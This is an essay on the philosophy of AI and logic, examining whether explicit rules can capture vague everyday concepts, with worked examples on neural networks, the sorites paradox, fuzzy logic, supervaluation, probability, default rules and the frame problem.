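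Dreyfus accepted this as an answer to Wittgenstein. Even if nobody can state how people *should* use a word in every case, there may be rules that describe how a particular person *does* use it. But he thought the phrase "laws of behaviour" was ambiguous. If it means the physical laws that govern the body, these presumably exist, and a computer could in principle solve the equations for a brain. That computer would process facts about chemistry rather than the information that the brain processes. AI researchers were hoping for laws at the level of information, and the physical laws don't guarantee that any exist.

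He added a practical objection based on Hans Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than about 2 × 10^47 bits per second for each gram of its mass. Simulating a brain as a physical object might therefore be impossible. But brains are intelligent despite being subject to the same limit, so it does not rule out intelligent machines, though it may rule out tracking every molecule or searching every possible line of reasoning.

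Seymour Papert, Minsky's co-author on *Perceptrons*, argued that even ordinary programs seem from outside to have no rules. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), a scathing memo about Dreyfus's earlier articles, describes a visitor asking Papert how a robot recognised building blocks. Part of the answer was that a block has nine visible edges from most angles, but the program might accept one with six, and if it found only four it might look again. Every detail raised further questions, and the visitor eventually gave up.

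Papert then imagined the machine sealed, with no copy of the program available, sorting cubes into two stacks. Observers could easily describe roughly what it was doing, but they might never discover exactly how it decided where each cube went. Even reading the program would not give them a rule about cubes, since its instructions look like "MOVEM FOO BAR" and do not mention edges. Papert joked that an observer who did not know there was a computer inside might announce that programs cannot simulate computers.

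The example undermines any direct inference from "nobody can state the rule" to "no program could do it". Anyone studying a trained network today is in much the same position as Papert's observers, except that they can look inside the network and still not find a readable rule.

Papert responded to Dreyfus's argument about family resemblance by asking what he meant by an "exactly similar" feature. If two noses have to match exactly, even two photographs of the same person have no feature in common, and even crude face-recognition programs don't work that way. If a rough match is enough, a program can look for one too, for instance by checking whether both noses are larger than average. Papert showed that Dreyfus had given no reason why such a program could not do as well as a person, but he did not show that it would.

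### Two exact programs for "bowl"

The chair formula in the first section gave graded answers. A simpler case, with invented figures, allows a direct comparison between a formula of that kind and a hard rule. Suppose that only the shape of a vessel matters, and let *r* be its width divided by its height. Under a hard rule, the vessel is a bowl if *r* is greater than 1.5, and otherwise it is not. A single artificial neuron uses the same measurement differently:

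*s* = 6 × (*r* − 1.5)

output = 1 / (1 + e^−*s*)

| Width ÷ height | Hard rule | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Not a bowl | 0.05 |
| 1.4 | Not a bowl | 0.35 |
| 1.6 | Bowl | 0.65 |
| 2.5 | Bowl | 0.998 |

The hard rule gives opposite answers for 1.4 and 1.6, although the two vessels look almost alike, and the same answer for 1.6 and 2.5, which look very different. The neuron's output rises gradually through the doubtful range and levels off where the case is clear. But both programs are exact and differ only in the shape of their response, and each always returns the same result for the same vessel.

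The 6 in the formula sets how steeply the output rises. Raising it to 600 makes the formula practically equivalent to the hard rule, with an output of 0.002 at a ratio of 1.49 and 0.998 at 1.51.

Both programs can take account of context, such as the imagined food in Labov's experiment, if a programmer specifies which context matters. For vessels that hold food, the programmer can lower the hard rule's cut-off to 1.3 or add 1.2 to the neuron's *s*. The hard rule then classifies a food vessel with a ratio of 1.4 as a bowl, and the neuron's score for it rises from 0.35 to 0.65. Neither program could have discovered that food was relevant, because its only inputs were width and height.

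The neuron reproduces the gradual change in people's answers, but not their vagueness, or lack of sharp lines. Its output passes 0.9 exactly when the ratio passes 1.866, whereas people have no exact point at which a vessel becomes "almost certainly a bowl".

Turing had dealt with the general point in 1950, when he considered the objection that the nervous system is continuous while a digital computer moves in steps. He imagined a digital computer imitating an analogue calculating machine, whose answers are slightly inexact. If asked for the value of π, the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. A questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

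### Hard rules and soft constraints

The bowl neuron has one input, but most everyday judgements involve many conflicting considerations. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) based his account of neural networks on the difference between applying rules to such cases and balancing constraints.

A *hard rule* has consequences by itself. If a program contains the rule "anything with a handle is a cup" and the vessel has a handle, the program can conclude that the vessel is a cup without looking at any other rule. Smolensky interpreted each connection in a network as a *soft constraint* of a certain strength: if one unit is active, another should be active too, or should not be. Other constraints can outweigh any single one, so conclusions follow only from the whole set, and new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before.

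The bowl neuron behaves this way once it has more inputs. Suppose a handle subtracts 2 from *s* and food adds 1.2 as before.

| What the program has been told | *s* | Output for "bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Width ÷ height is 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| ... and it has a handle | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| ... and it holds soup | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The vessel first looks like a bowl, then more like a cup, then like a bowl again. A program with default rules, which hold unless an exception is known, can also withdraw a conclusion, so this ability is not unique to networks.

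Smolensky described a network that did something similar for whole rooms. Researchers asked people to describe imagined rooms using 40 features, such as having a window or containing a toilet, and calculated the network's connection strengths from the answers. Given a room with a ceiling and an oven, the network settled into a state in which the room also had a coffee pot and a coffee cup, but no computer and no fireplace. The nearest thing to a concept of a kitchen was a combination of features that the connections favoured, as no unit stood for "kitchen".

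Another of his examples explains why a soft system can look as if it follows hard rules. He and a colleague built a network that answered questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. They represented Ohm's law with many separate units, each standing for one permitted combination of changes in current, voltage and resistance, rather than storing it as a rule. Given a properly posed problem and unlimited time, the network always reached the answer that Ohm's law requires. Given contradictory information, it satisfied as many constraints as it could, whereas a strict logical system can derive any conclusion from a contradiction. The researchers had built this knowledge in by hand, so the network's soft behaviour did not depend on training.

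A symbolic programmer could copy everything described so far. Smolensky acknowledged that people had already softened rule-based systems by giving rules numerical strengths and degrees of match. He thought networks had the advantage because their softness came automatically, while someone had to add machinery for it in a symbolic system.

Smolensky favoured networks in which a single unit stands for something finer than any word, and a concept is a pattern of activity across many units. Symbolic AI, by contrast, used symbols with roughly the meanings of words, such as "cup" and "handle". He argued that exact laws hold for the units, while any rule about cups and handles is only an approximation. He compared this to physics, where Newton's laws work well for large objects although quantum mechanics describes what is happening underneath. The bowl neuron is soft, but it does not go as far as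 Smolensky proposed, because its inputs still have ordinary names. A network that works from pixels comes much closer to his proposal.

On this view, premise 2 is true of conditions stated in everyday concepts, but intelligence does not depend on such conditions because the exact rules are at a lower level. Smolensky did not claim to have shown this, and he called his rejection of the symbolic approach a hunch. In 1988 he thought it was far from clear whether networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks. That doubt has not lasted, but the power of later networks does not prove that they work the way he described.

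### Networks as programs, and programs as networks

A trained neural network running on a digital computer is an exact program. It consists of a long series of multiplications, additions and similar steps that a person could in principle carry out with pencil and paper. A language model may give different answers to the same question because it chooses at random among likely next words, but it also follows an exact procedure to make that choice. So if a neural network can apply the word "bowl" as well as people do, an exact program can.

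Smolensky made the same point in 1988. He called the choice between networks and conventional computers, considered only as kinds of machine, a "nonissue", because each can simulate the other. The symbols in a program that simulates a network stand for the activity of units and the strength of connections, and none of them has to stand for a bowl.

Nearly four decades later, in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) translated in the other direction, turning programs of explicit rules into transformers. The programs are production systems, one of the oldest forms of symbolic AI. Each rule has a condition and an action, and when the stored information meets the condition, the action changes that information.

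Their test task was to copy a pattern from one example. The example might pair "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)". Given "my big dog was chased by a small black cat", the system should produce "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The same method has to work on strings of random characters, so knowing about dogs and compilers doesn't help.

Smolensky and colleagues translated the rules into a network using two compilers, which are programs that translate between computer languages. The first turned the rules into instructions for a simplified symbolic version of a transformer, and the second turned those instructions into connection strengths. In a transformer, each position in the text sends out a query, and other positions offer keys that may match it. In this network, matching a query to a key checks a rule's condition, and the value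 that comes back carries out the rule's action. Each layer corresponds to one rule. The researchers know what each connection is for because they designed them all.

The rule language is also universal, meaning it can express any computation a computer can perform, given enough memory and time. So a suitable transformer can run any symbolic program, just as a symbolic program can run any transformer. The design differs from ordinary transformers in that attention to a position is all or nothing. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their result is about what transformers can compute. They did not show that training produces such a network or that existing language models work like this one.

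### Which premise fails

The argument defeats rule-based AI only if, in the same sense of "rule", everyday concepts cannot be put into rules and rule-based programs can use nothing but rules.

| Meaning of "rule" | Do everyday concepts lack such rules? (premise 2) | Are rule-based programs limited to them? (premise 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A definition: conditions that every member meets and nothing else does | Probably, at least for broad categories such as furniture | No. They can also count features, weigh them or assign probabilities |
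| Any readable instruction in terms of concepts that people use, with weights and exceptions allowed | Nobody has established this | Yes, because this is roughly what "rule-based" means |
| Any exact step that a computer carries out | No, if a network on a digital computer can master the concepts | Yes, but so are neural networks |

If a rule is a definition, premise 3 fails, because a rule-based program can use the bowl neuron's formula instead.

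If a rule is any exact step, the argument cannot favour neural networks, because a network on a digital computer also runs by exact steps. If premise 2 is true, such a network must fail like any other program, and if the network can master everyday concepts, premise 2 is false. A network built from analogue hardware might avoid this problem, but the argument would then support analogue hardware rather than neural networks, and today's successful networks do not need analogue hardware.

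The question remains open under the middle meaning. Dreyfus, Minsky and Smolensky all gave reasons to doubt that readable instructions could capture common sense, but their evidence was mainly failed or narrow attempts. Such evidence can show that the task is hard, but to show that it is impossible, the three writers would have needed to rule out every set of weights, exceptions and contexts that anyone might write.

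### Who writes the rules, and how many

The number of rules a concept needs depends partly on the language used to write them. Minsky gave an example from logic. To express "at least two of A, B, C and D" using only "and" and "or", a programmer has to list six pairs: A and B, A and C, and so on. In a language with a counting operation, the same rule takes one short line. For "at least ten of these twenty features", the list has 184,756 combinations, but the counting rule is still one line. A concept whose members share a family resemblance but no common feature can therefore have a very short rule, if the features are known and the language has a way to count them.

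For most everyday concepts, the features are not known in advance, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much knowledge is involved. Dreyfus described an early attempt from the 1960s, a program by Ross Quillian that was meant to store the meanings of words and build new definitions from old ones. It held only 50 to 60 words, and after two years Quillian concluded that the larger task was too difficult at the time. Minsky estimated that the program contained a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would need about a million. Dreyfus asked whether the stored information would grow in proportion to the number of words or much faster, but he found no answer.

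Adding rules also creates problems. Minsky noted that a typical successful commercial system ran on a few hundred rules. When such a system makes a mistake, the programmer adds another rule. This works well at first, but each new rule is more likely than the last to interact unexpectedly with the others. Three hundred rules form 44,850 pairs, and a million rules form about 500 billion. Most pairs will never conflict, but no programmer could check them all.

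Turing had foreseen the shortage of labour. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and guessed that a machine would need roughly a billion digits of storage to converse convincingly. At that rate, sixty people could write the program in fifty years if they never had to discard any work. He wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed building a simple machine that could learn, then educating it like a child.

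Turing also considered whether a machine that follows fixed rules can learn, since learning seems to change the rules. He answered that learning changes only the less fundamental rules, which are temporary, and he compared this to the United States Constitution. Modern neural network training fits this description, since the training procedure stays the same while the connection strengths change.

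Neural networks have their clearest advantage in learning. Smolensky and colleagues point out that decades of work on English grammar never produced a set of rules that covers the language as people use it, whereas trained transformers write complex English almost without error. They add that if these transformers turn out to process symbols internally, that ability will have arisen from training on data, which nobody has achieved with purely symbolic methods.

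However, training does not usually produce rules that people can read. Smolensky and colleagues describe a 2023 attempt by Friedman and others to learn readable rules through training, using a restricted transformer whose trained connections translate directly into a Python program. It learned the simpler tasks, and people could read the resulting programs, but it had difficulty with long inputs and with finding short programs.

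## Logics for blurred boundaries and for rules with exceptions

Whether readable instructions could capture everyday concepts depends partly on what they can express. Philosophers and logicians have developed several exact ways to reason with vague words, mostly in response to an ancient puzzle about heaps. AI researchers have developed separate methods for rules with exceptions.

### The sorites paradox

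The puzzle is the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) reports that historians usually credit it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One version starts from 10,000 grains of sand:

- 10,000 grains make a heap.
- If 10,000 grains make a heap, then 9,999 grains make a heap.
- If 9,999 grains make a heap, then 9,998 grains make a heap.
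- And so on, down to: if 2 grains make a heap, then 1 grain makes a heap.
- Therefore, 1 grain makes a heap.

The argument uses only one rule of inference, modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false, allows each of the 9,999 steps, but together they lead from an obviously true statement to an obviously false one.

If 10,000 grains make a heap and 1 grain does not, classical logic implies that at least one step is false, so at some point removing a single grain turns a heap into something else. A programmer who uses classical logic can therefore include all the steps, in which case the program will conclude that one grain is a heap, or include both obvious facts, which imply a sharp cut-off somewhere.

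The same reasoning causes trouble in ordinary life. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes a dieter who thinks, correctly, that one more chocolate will make no difference that matters.

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, who helped create modern logic, held that logic does not apply to vague words and that an ideal language would not contain any. Excluding vague words is reasonable for a tax program, whose designers can define "child" as "under eighteen", but it does not help a program that has to understand what people say.

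### Degrees of truth

Fuzzy logic gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 (wholly false) and 1 (wholly true). Its best-known version for this puzzle comes from the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, who developed it decades before Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. If *a* and *b* are the degrees of truth of A and B, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives these formulas:

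| Statement | Degree of truth |
|---|---|
| Not A | 1 − *a* |
| A and B | The smaller of *a* and *b* |
| A or B | The larger of *a* and *b* |
| If A then B | 1 − *a* + *b*, but never more than 1 |

The conditional "if A, then B" is wholly true if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its truth value is 1 minus the difference between the truth values of A and B.

Suppose each of the 9,999 steps is 0.9999 true. Then 1 − *a* + *b* is at least 0.9999, so *b* is at least *a* − 0.0001. Each use of modus ponens can lose 0.0001 of truth, and the losses add up:

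| Grains | Steps taken | Guaranteed truth of "this is a heap" |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 9,999 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| 7,500 | 2,500 | 0.75 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 9,999 | 0.0001 |

By the end, the argument guarantees only that "one grain is a heap" is at least 0.0001 true. The paradox is so persuasive because every step is very nearly true, and people don't notice the small losses of truth until thousands of them have accumulated.

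The answer depends on which fuzzy logic the programmer chooses, and the word "heap" doesn't determine which one is right. Łukasiewicz logic adds up how far each premise falls short of full truth. Product logic multiplies the premises' degrees of truth, and 0.9999 multiplied by itself 9,999 times is still about 0.37. Gödel logic takes the smallest degree among the premises, which guarantees that "one grain is a heap" is at least 0.9999 true. To avoid that result, a user of Gödel logic has to assign some of the steps a much lower degree of truth.

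The even decline in the table is also unrealistic, since 5,000 grains clearly make a heap. A decline that happens entirely between 120 grains and 20 is more plausible. Each of the 100 steps in that range is then 0.99 true, all the other steps are wholly true, and "70 grains make a heap" is half true. This range is invented, but it makes the rival theories easy to compare.

### Trouble with "half true"

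If "this is a heap" is half true of the 70-grain pile, so is "this is not a heap". Joining two statements with "and" gives the smaller of their truth values, here 0.5, so "this is a heap and it is not a heap" is also half true. A defender of fuzzy logic can point out that people say "it is and it isn't" about borderline cases.

Williamson (2016) gives an example that is harder to explain away. Two piles, one on the left and one on the right, match grain for grain. Whenever someone removes a grain from one, they remove the matching grain from the other. When each pile is down to 70 grains, "there is a heap on the right and no heap on the left" comes out half true. But it should be wholly false, because the piles are still identical.

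Fuzzy logic also has a stronger "and", with the value *a* + *b* − 1, or 0 if that is negative. It makes the contradiction and Williamson's statement wholly false, as they should be. But it also makes "there is a heap on the right and a heap on the left" wholly false, although each half of that statement is half true and either both piles are heaps or neither is. No other formula for "and" can fix this, because the parts of both statements about the piles have the values 0.5 and 0.5, and any formula that uses only those values must give both statements the same result.

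Critics also ask what a degree of truth is, and why a pile should get 0.5 rather than 0.52. Robin Giles gave one answer in 1974, using a betting game. Each simple statement has a test that may fail, such as asking a passer-by whether the pile is a heap, and a player who asserts the statement pays a dollar if the test fails. The statement's degree of truth is its chance of passing, so a statement with degree 0.5 has a 50% chance of failing. A player who asserts "if A then B" has to assert B if the opponent asserts A. If A and B have degrees of truth *a* and *b*, the player's expected loss is then (1 − *b*) − (1 − *a*), or *a* − *b*, and the opponent asserts A only if this is positive. Subtracting the loss from 1 gives 1 − *a* + *b*, which is Łukasiewicz's formula. For "if 70 grains make a heap, then 69 do", the expected loss is one cent and the degree of truth is 0.99.

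The game gives the numbers a meaning, but someone still has to find out how often each test fails. A single scale may also be too simple for some concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if two reddish patches differ in hue, brightness and saturation, there may be no answer to which is redder.

Łukasiewicz logic is also harder to automate than classical logic when statements contain "all" or "some". Without those words, checking whether a statement is valid is in the same class of difficulty in both logics. With them, classical logic has a mechanical system of axioms and finite proofs that yields every valid statement, but the logician Bruno Scarpellini proved in 1962 that Łukasiewicz logic can have no such system.

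### Many acceptable lines

*Supervaluation* assumes that speakers have never decided exactly where heaps begin. There are many acceptable ways to draw the line, and a statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, the main early defence of the theory, argued that making a sentence more precise should not change its truth value, so a vague sentence that speakers could sharpen into either a truth or a falsehood must have been neither to begin with.

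Suppose the acceptable cut-offs are the hundred whole numbers from 21 to 120, and a pile is a heap if its number of grains is at least the cut-off. A pile of 5,000 grains is a heap on every cut-off, and a pile of 5 is a heap on none. A pile of 70 is a heap on the fifty cut-offs from 21 to 70 but not on the other fifty, so "70 grains make a heap" is neither true nor false. "It is a heap or it is not" is still true, because it holds on every cut-off. Williamson's statement about the duplicate piles is false on every cut-off, which is the right result.

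Each cut-off makes exactly one step of the sorites argument fail. If the cut-off is 64 grains, the failing step is "if 64 grains make a heap, then 63 do". "Some step fails" is therefore true on every cut-off, although no particular step fails on all of them. Many people find this hard to accept, because it means "there is a last grain that matters" is true even though it isn't true of any particular grain that it is the last one. Supervaluationists reply that a boundary is sharp only if this is true of some particular grain.

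The theory keeps all the laws of classical logic, but some familiar ways of reasoning fail once the language includes "definitely". If "this is a heap" is true on every cut-off, then "this is definitely a heap" is also true, so the second statement follows from the first. Classical logic would let us conclude that "if this is a heap, then it is definitely a heap" is a logical truth. But that conditional is false for a pile of 70 grains on a cut-off of 50, because the pile is a heap on that cut-off but not on every cut-off.

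A program can apply supervaluation by running classical logic once for each cut-off and reporting only the conclusions on which all the runs agree. The programmer has to supply the list of acceptable cut-offs, and it is unclear why the list should begin at 21 and not 22. Philosophers call this problem *higher-order vagueness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with twilight, the borderline between day and night, since people are just as unsure when twilight begins. Fuzzy logic has the same difficulty, because there is a smallest pile that is a heap to degree 1, and so does the bowl neuron from the previous section.

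### One hidden line

Williamson defends *epistemicism*, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries nobody can ever locate. On this view, classical logic needs no changes, and the sorites paradox fails because one of its steps is false.

Williamson explains this ignorance by arguing that knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose a heap needs at least 64 grains, and someone judges that a 64-grain pile is a heap. They are right, but only by luck, because they would have said the same of 63 grains and been wrong. So they don't know that the pile is a heap. People can know that a pile is a heap only when slightly smaller piles are heaps too.

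Explaining why the line falls at 64 is harder. Williamson says its position depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Critics object that this adds a second mystery, since nobody could recognise the correct way to get from usage to boundaries without already knowing the boundaries.

Epistemicism doesn't give programmers a number for the boundary, but it suggests they can treat the boundary like any other unknown quantity and assign probabilities to where it might be.

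### Probabilities over lines and clusters

If the hundred cut-offs from 21 to 120 are equally likely, the probability that 70 grains make a heap is 0.5. This is the same number as the fuzzy degree of truth above, but it behaves differently when statements are combined:

| Statement about the 70-grain piles | Fuzzy logic, ordinary "and" | Fuzzy logic, strong "and" | Supervaluation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
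| The right-hand pile is a heap | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither true nor false | 0.5 |
| It is a heap and it is not a heap | 0.5 | 0 | False | 0 |
| There is a heap on the right and no heap on the left | 0.5 | 0 | False | 0 |
| Both piles are heaps | 0.5 | 0 | Neither true nor false | 0.5 |

Probability gives sensible answers in every row because it accounts for how the statements are connected. It also explains the appeal of the sorites argument. Each of the hundred steps from 120 grains down to 20 has a 99% chance of being correct, but exactly one must fail, so the probability that they are all correct is zero.

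The obvious objection is that the probability may not be about anything. An epistemicist can say that it concerns a real but hidden boundary. Borel used it to describe variation between speakers. Edgington uses "verities", degrees of closeness to clear truth that combine as probabilities do. Her theory shows that degrees of truth don't have to follow the formulas of fuzzy logic.

A probabilistic program can also represent vagueness and ignorance of the facts separately and combine them in one calculation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a judgement like "Safia is tall" as involving uncertainty about both her height and the threshold for "tall". In Borel's model of "tall", a man of exactly 185 cm has an 84% chance of counting as tall. If 185 cm is only an estimate, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the chance falls to 76%. Measuring him would remove the uncertainty about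 his height, but not about the threshold.

For a concept without an obvious scale, a program can use clusters instead of a threshold. Suppose the ratio of width to height averages 1 for cups and 2 for bowls, each group is spread around its average in a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of about 0.41, and cups and bowls are equally common. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability that a vessel with ratio *r* is a bowl:

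1 / (1 + e^−6(*r* − 1.5))

This is the bowl neuron's formula, but here the 6 and the 1.5 come from measuring some cups and bowls and calculating two averages and a spread. Someone still has to decide to measure width and height.

### Concepts as regions in a space

In *Symbolic, Conceptual and Subconceptual Representations*, Gärdenfors argued that symbolic AI starts with a given set of predicates, such as "red" or "bowl", and does not explain well where new ones come from. Neural networks can learn new categories, but people often cannot tell what the network has represented. He proposed a level of representation between the two, which he called *conceptual spaces*.

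A conceptual space has dimensions that stand for qualities such as temperature, weight, brightness or pitch. An object is a point in the space, a property is a region, and two objects are similar if their points are close together. Pitch runs in a line from low to high, but tones an octave apart also sound alike because they share many of their higher frequencies, so a line alone cannot represent how similar tones are.

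An example with invented figures shows how such a space can represent borderline cases and the effect of context. Suppose a typical cup is 8 cm wide and 9 cm tall, and a typical bowl is 16 cm wide and 7 cm tall. A vessel 13 cm wide and 12 cm tall is equally far from both, so it is a borderline case. If the vessel's purpose makes width matter twice as much, it is closer to the bowl, and if width matters half as much, it is closer to the cup. The same measurements can therefore lead to different classifications in different situations, as long as something sets the weights.

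Gärdenfors saw the three levels as complementary, with networks reducing sensory data to a few dimensions and symbols naming regions of the resulting space. He thought networks learned similarities too slowly unless their designers built in some structure. The embeddings inside language models are also spaces in which distance can represent similarity, but they have far more dimensions than Gärdenfors wanted, and their dimensions come from training and have no names. A space with a few named dimensions is readable enough to be part of a rule-based program.

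### Water in an eggplant

Two AI researchers, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth, compared degrees of truth with probability in an online dispute, using harder examples than heaps. Ngo argued that good reasoning should rely on statements that have degrees of truth, rather than ones that are simply true or false. One of his examples came from David Chapman, a writer who has also worked in AI. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. They can't see any, so they ask where it is, and are told that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

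Ngo took this as a claim that is true in one sense and false in another, and suggested that an intermediate degree of truth could represent that. Wentworth replied that a single number leaves out the most important part, the sense the speaker had in mind. A thirsty person and someone checking whether the vegetables have dried out mean different things by the same question. He similarly argued that what matters about the claim that a shop is 500 metres away is the size of the error, which is a distance rather than a degree of falsehood.

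A defender of fuzzy logic in the same debate suggested that context could set the degree of truth a statement needs before people accept it. This works for "bald", since a stricter standard excludes people in a predictable order. It does not work for the eggplant, because raising or lowering a single standard cannot change which of two examples is better. For the thirsty person, a bottle of mineral water is a better example of "water in the refrigerator" than an eggplant is, but for the person checking the vegetables it is a worse one.

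Wentworth's alternative was to treat the meaning of a sentence as an unknown variable and assign probabilities to its possible values. Ngo objected that sometimes there is nothing to be uncertain about. For example, a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in a hundred years may never have thought about whether that includes a future in which people have genetically engineered themselves into another species. Even a complete scan of the friend's brain might not reveal an answer. Wentworth accepted this but denied that it was a problem, because probability theory doesn't require every variable in a model to correspond to a physical fact. Uncertainty about a meaning can therefore remain even when every physical fact is known.

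Ngo's best counterexample concerns logical consequences. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and it implies that "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from its centre". Someone who gives the first statement a probability of 0.8 should therefore give the second at least 0.8, but the second is plainly false because the Earth has mountains.

The example is just as awkward for fuzzy logic. If the first statement is 0.8 true and the connecting rule is wholly true, Łukasiewicz's formula also makes the conclusion at least 0.8 true. The false conclusion comes from changing the meaning of "sphere" partway through the argument, and probability handles this better because it can keep track of the meaning. If "sphere" means "exactly spherical", the first statement is false. If it means "roughly spherical", the first statement is true but implies only that the distances are roughly equal.

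Ngo proposed judging whole models instead of single statements. For example, a spherical model of the Earth is closer to the truth than a flat one, and it is good for astronomy but useless for choosing a place to ski. In a later review of his argument, he conceded that most formal accounts of fuzzy truth seem pretty useless, and he regretted starting with them. He still thought that vagueness is different from uncertainty and that models have something like degrees of truth, though nobody knows exactly how to define those degrees.

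On these examples, probability over possible meanings works better than a single degree of truth. But it requires a list of the possible meanings, and Wentworth agreed that probability theory provides little or no guidance on how to find them.

### Birds, penguins and default rules

None of these methods is designed for a rule like "birds fly", because a penguin is an exception to the rule and not a borderline case.

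In classical logic, "all birds fly", "all penguins are birds" and "no penguin flies" contradict each other if any penguin exists. A programmer can change the first rule to "all birds that are not penguins fly", but then the program cannot conclude that a bird flies until it has established that the bird is not a penguin. The rule also needs exceptions for ostriches, newly hatched chicks, birds with broken wings and birds covered in oil. Nobody can list in advance everything that might stop a rule from applying, which John McCarthy, a founder of logic-based AI, called the *qualification problem*.

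The trouble comes from *monotonicity*, the property of classical logic that adding information can add conclusions but never remove any. Everyday reasoning lacks this property. Lawyers have long used rules that hold unless someone shows a reason against them, and according to *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the word "defeasible" to philosophy in 1948 in his work on law.

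A *default rule* builds this into a program. An example is "If something is a bird, and nothing known implies that it does not fly, conclude that it flies." Given only that Tweety is a bird, the program concludes that Tweety flies. If it is then told that Tweety is a penguin, a rule about penguins implies that Tweety does not fly. The default rule's condition no longer holds, so the program withdraws its earlier conclusion. The program can use the default rule without first ruling out every possible exception, and the programmer can add exceptions later without rewriting the rule. In the same way, a program could treat clocks as furniture by default and still exclude Big Ben.

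In McCarthy's own method, circumscription, a rule can state that birds fly unless they are abnormal, and the program assumes that as few things are abnormal as the facts allow. The philosopher John Pollock built defeasible reasoning into OSCAR, a design for artificial agents. In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, he used it to propose solutions to the qualification problem and the related frame problem.

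Default rules can conflict. In a standard textbook case, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. A program can leave open whether Nixon was a pacifist, or a programmer can rank the rules so that one overrides the other. For Tweety, the natural ranking puts the rule about penguins first because it is more specific, but that method can't rank the rules about Nixon, since neither "Quaker" nor "Republican" is more specific than the other.

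A system that uses probabilities can also withdraw a conclusion when it learns more. The chance that something flies may be 90% given that it is a bird and 0% given that it is a penguin. A default rule handles the same exception without percentages, which is an advantage when nobody knows them.

### The frame problem

Exceptions become harder to manage when things change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with two rules:

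- After someone paints an object a certain colour, it has that colour.
- After someone moves an object to a certain place, it is in that place.

Suppose someone paints a red object blue in the house and then moves it to the garden. Given only rules for what painting and moving change, classical logic can show that the object is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because the rules don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add rules saying that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, and each action changing only one property, a complete list would need 99,900 of these rules. The *frame problem*, in its original form, is how to avoid writing them.

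A natural solution is a default rule that every property stays as it was unless there is evidence that it has changed. A programmer can add exceptions later, such as a rule that moving an object into a pot of paint changes its colour.

In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that a simple version of this rule fails. In their example, the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots at a man. The program should conclude that the gun stayed loaded and the man died. But the rule also allows a story in which the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait and the man survived. Each story contains one departure from "things stay as they were", so a program that only minimises such departures cannot pick out the sensible one.

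Later methods avoid this by listing what can cause each property to change. An object is blue after an action, for example, if the action painted it blue, or if it was already blue and the action did not paint it another colour. This takes roughly one rule for each property instead of one for nearly every pair of action and property. It also rules out the conclusion that the gun unloads itself, since waiting isn't a listed cause of unloading. By 2016, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy described the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

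Philosophers have used the same name for the wider problem of how a machine can tell what is relevant. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard should update its record of the cup's location and can leave almost everything else unchanged. But if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is ready to fill, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that the shelf is clear. A programmer could write rules saying what is relevant in each situation, but the robot would then need rules for recognising situations, which is the regress that worried Dreyfus.

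Fast searching does not remove this difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody first has to see that they matter to the task. Language models can now pick out what is relevant across a huge range of subjects well enough to be useful. However, they learned to do it from examples, and nobody has written the equivalent rules.

### Where the numbers and exceptions come from

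These methods show that explicit rules can represent vague concepts. A readable program can give graded answers, leave borderline cases undecided, shift a boundary with the context, and withdraw a conclusion when an exception applies. Some of the methods handle contradictions and duplicate piles badly, but the others avoid those faults.

Representing a concept still requires specifying its details. A programmer could survey speakers on where they draw the line for "tall", but would have to repeat the survey for jockeys, basketball players and children. For a concept with 20 yes-or-no features, a complete table of probabilities has 1,048,576 entries. A weighted sum needs only 21 numbers, but it assumes that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the other features, which is often false.

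When a program has to answer yes or no, the cut-off can depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that sending out an unseaworthy ferry is nine times as bad as keeping a seaworthy one in port. The program should then let a ferry sail only if the probability that it is seaworthy is above 0.9, because at exactly 0.9 the expected harm from letting it sail equals the expected harm from keeping it in port. The calculation is simple, but people have to judge how much worse one mistake is than the other.

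Default rules reduce the work of handling exceptions, because a program can act before anyone has thought of them all. But someone or something still has to supply exceptions such as the fact that penguins don't fly.

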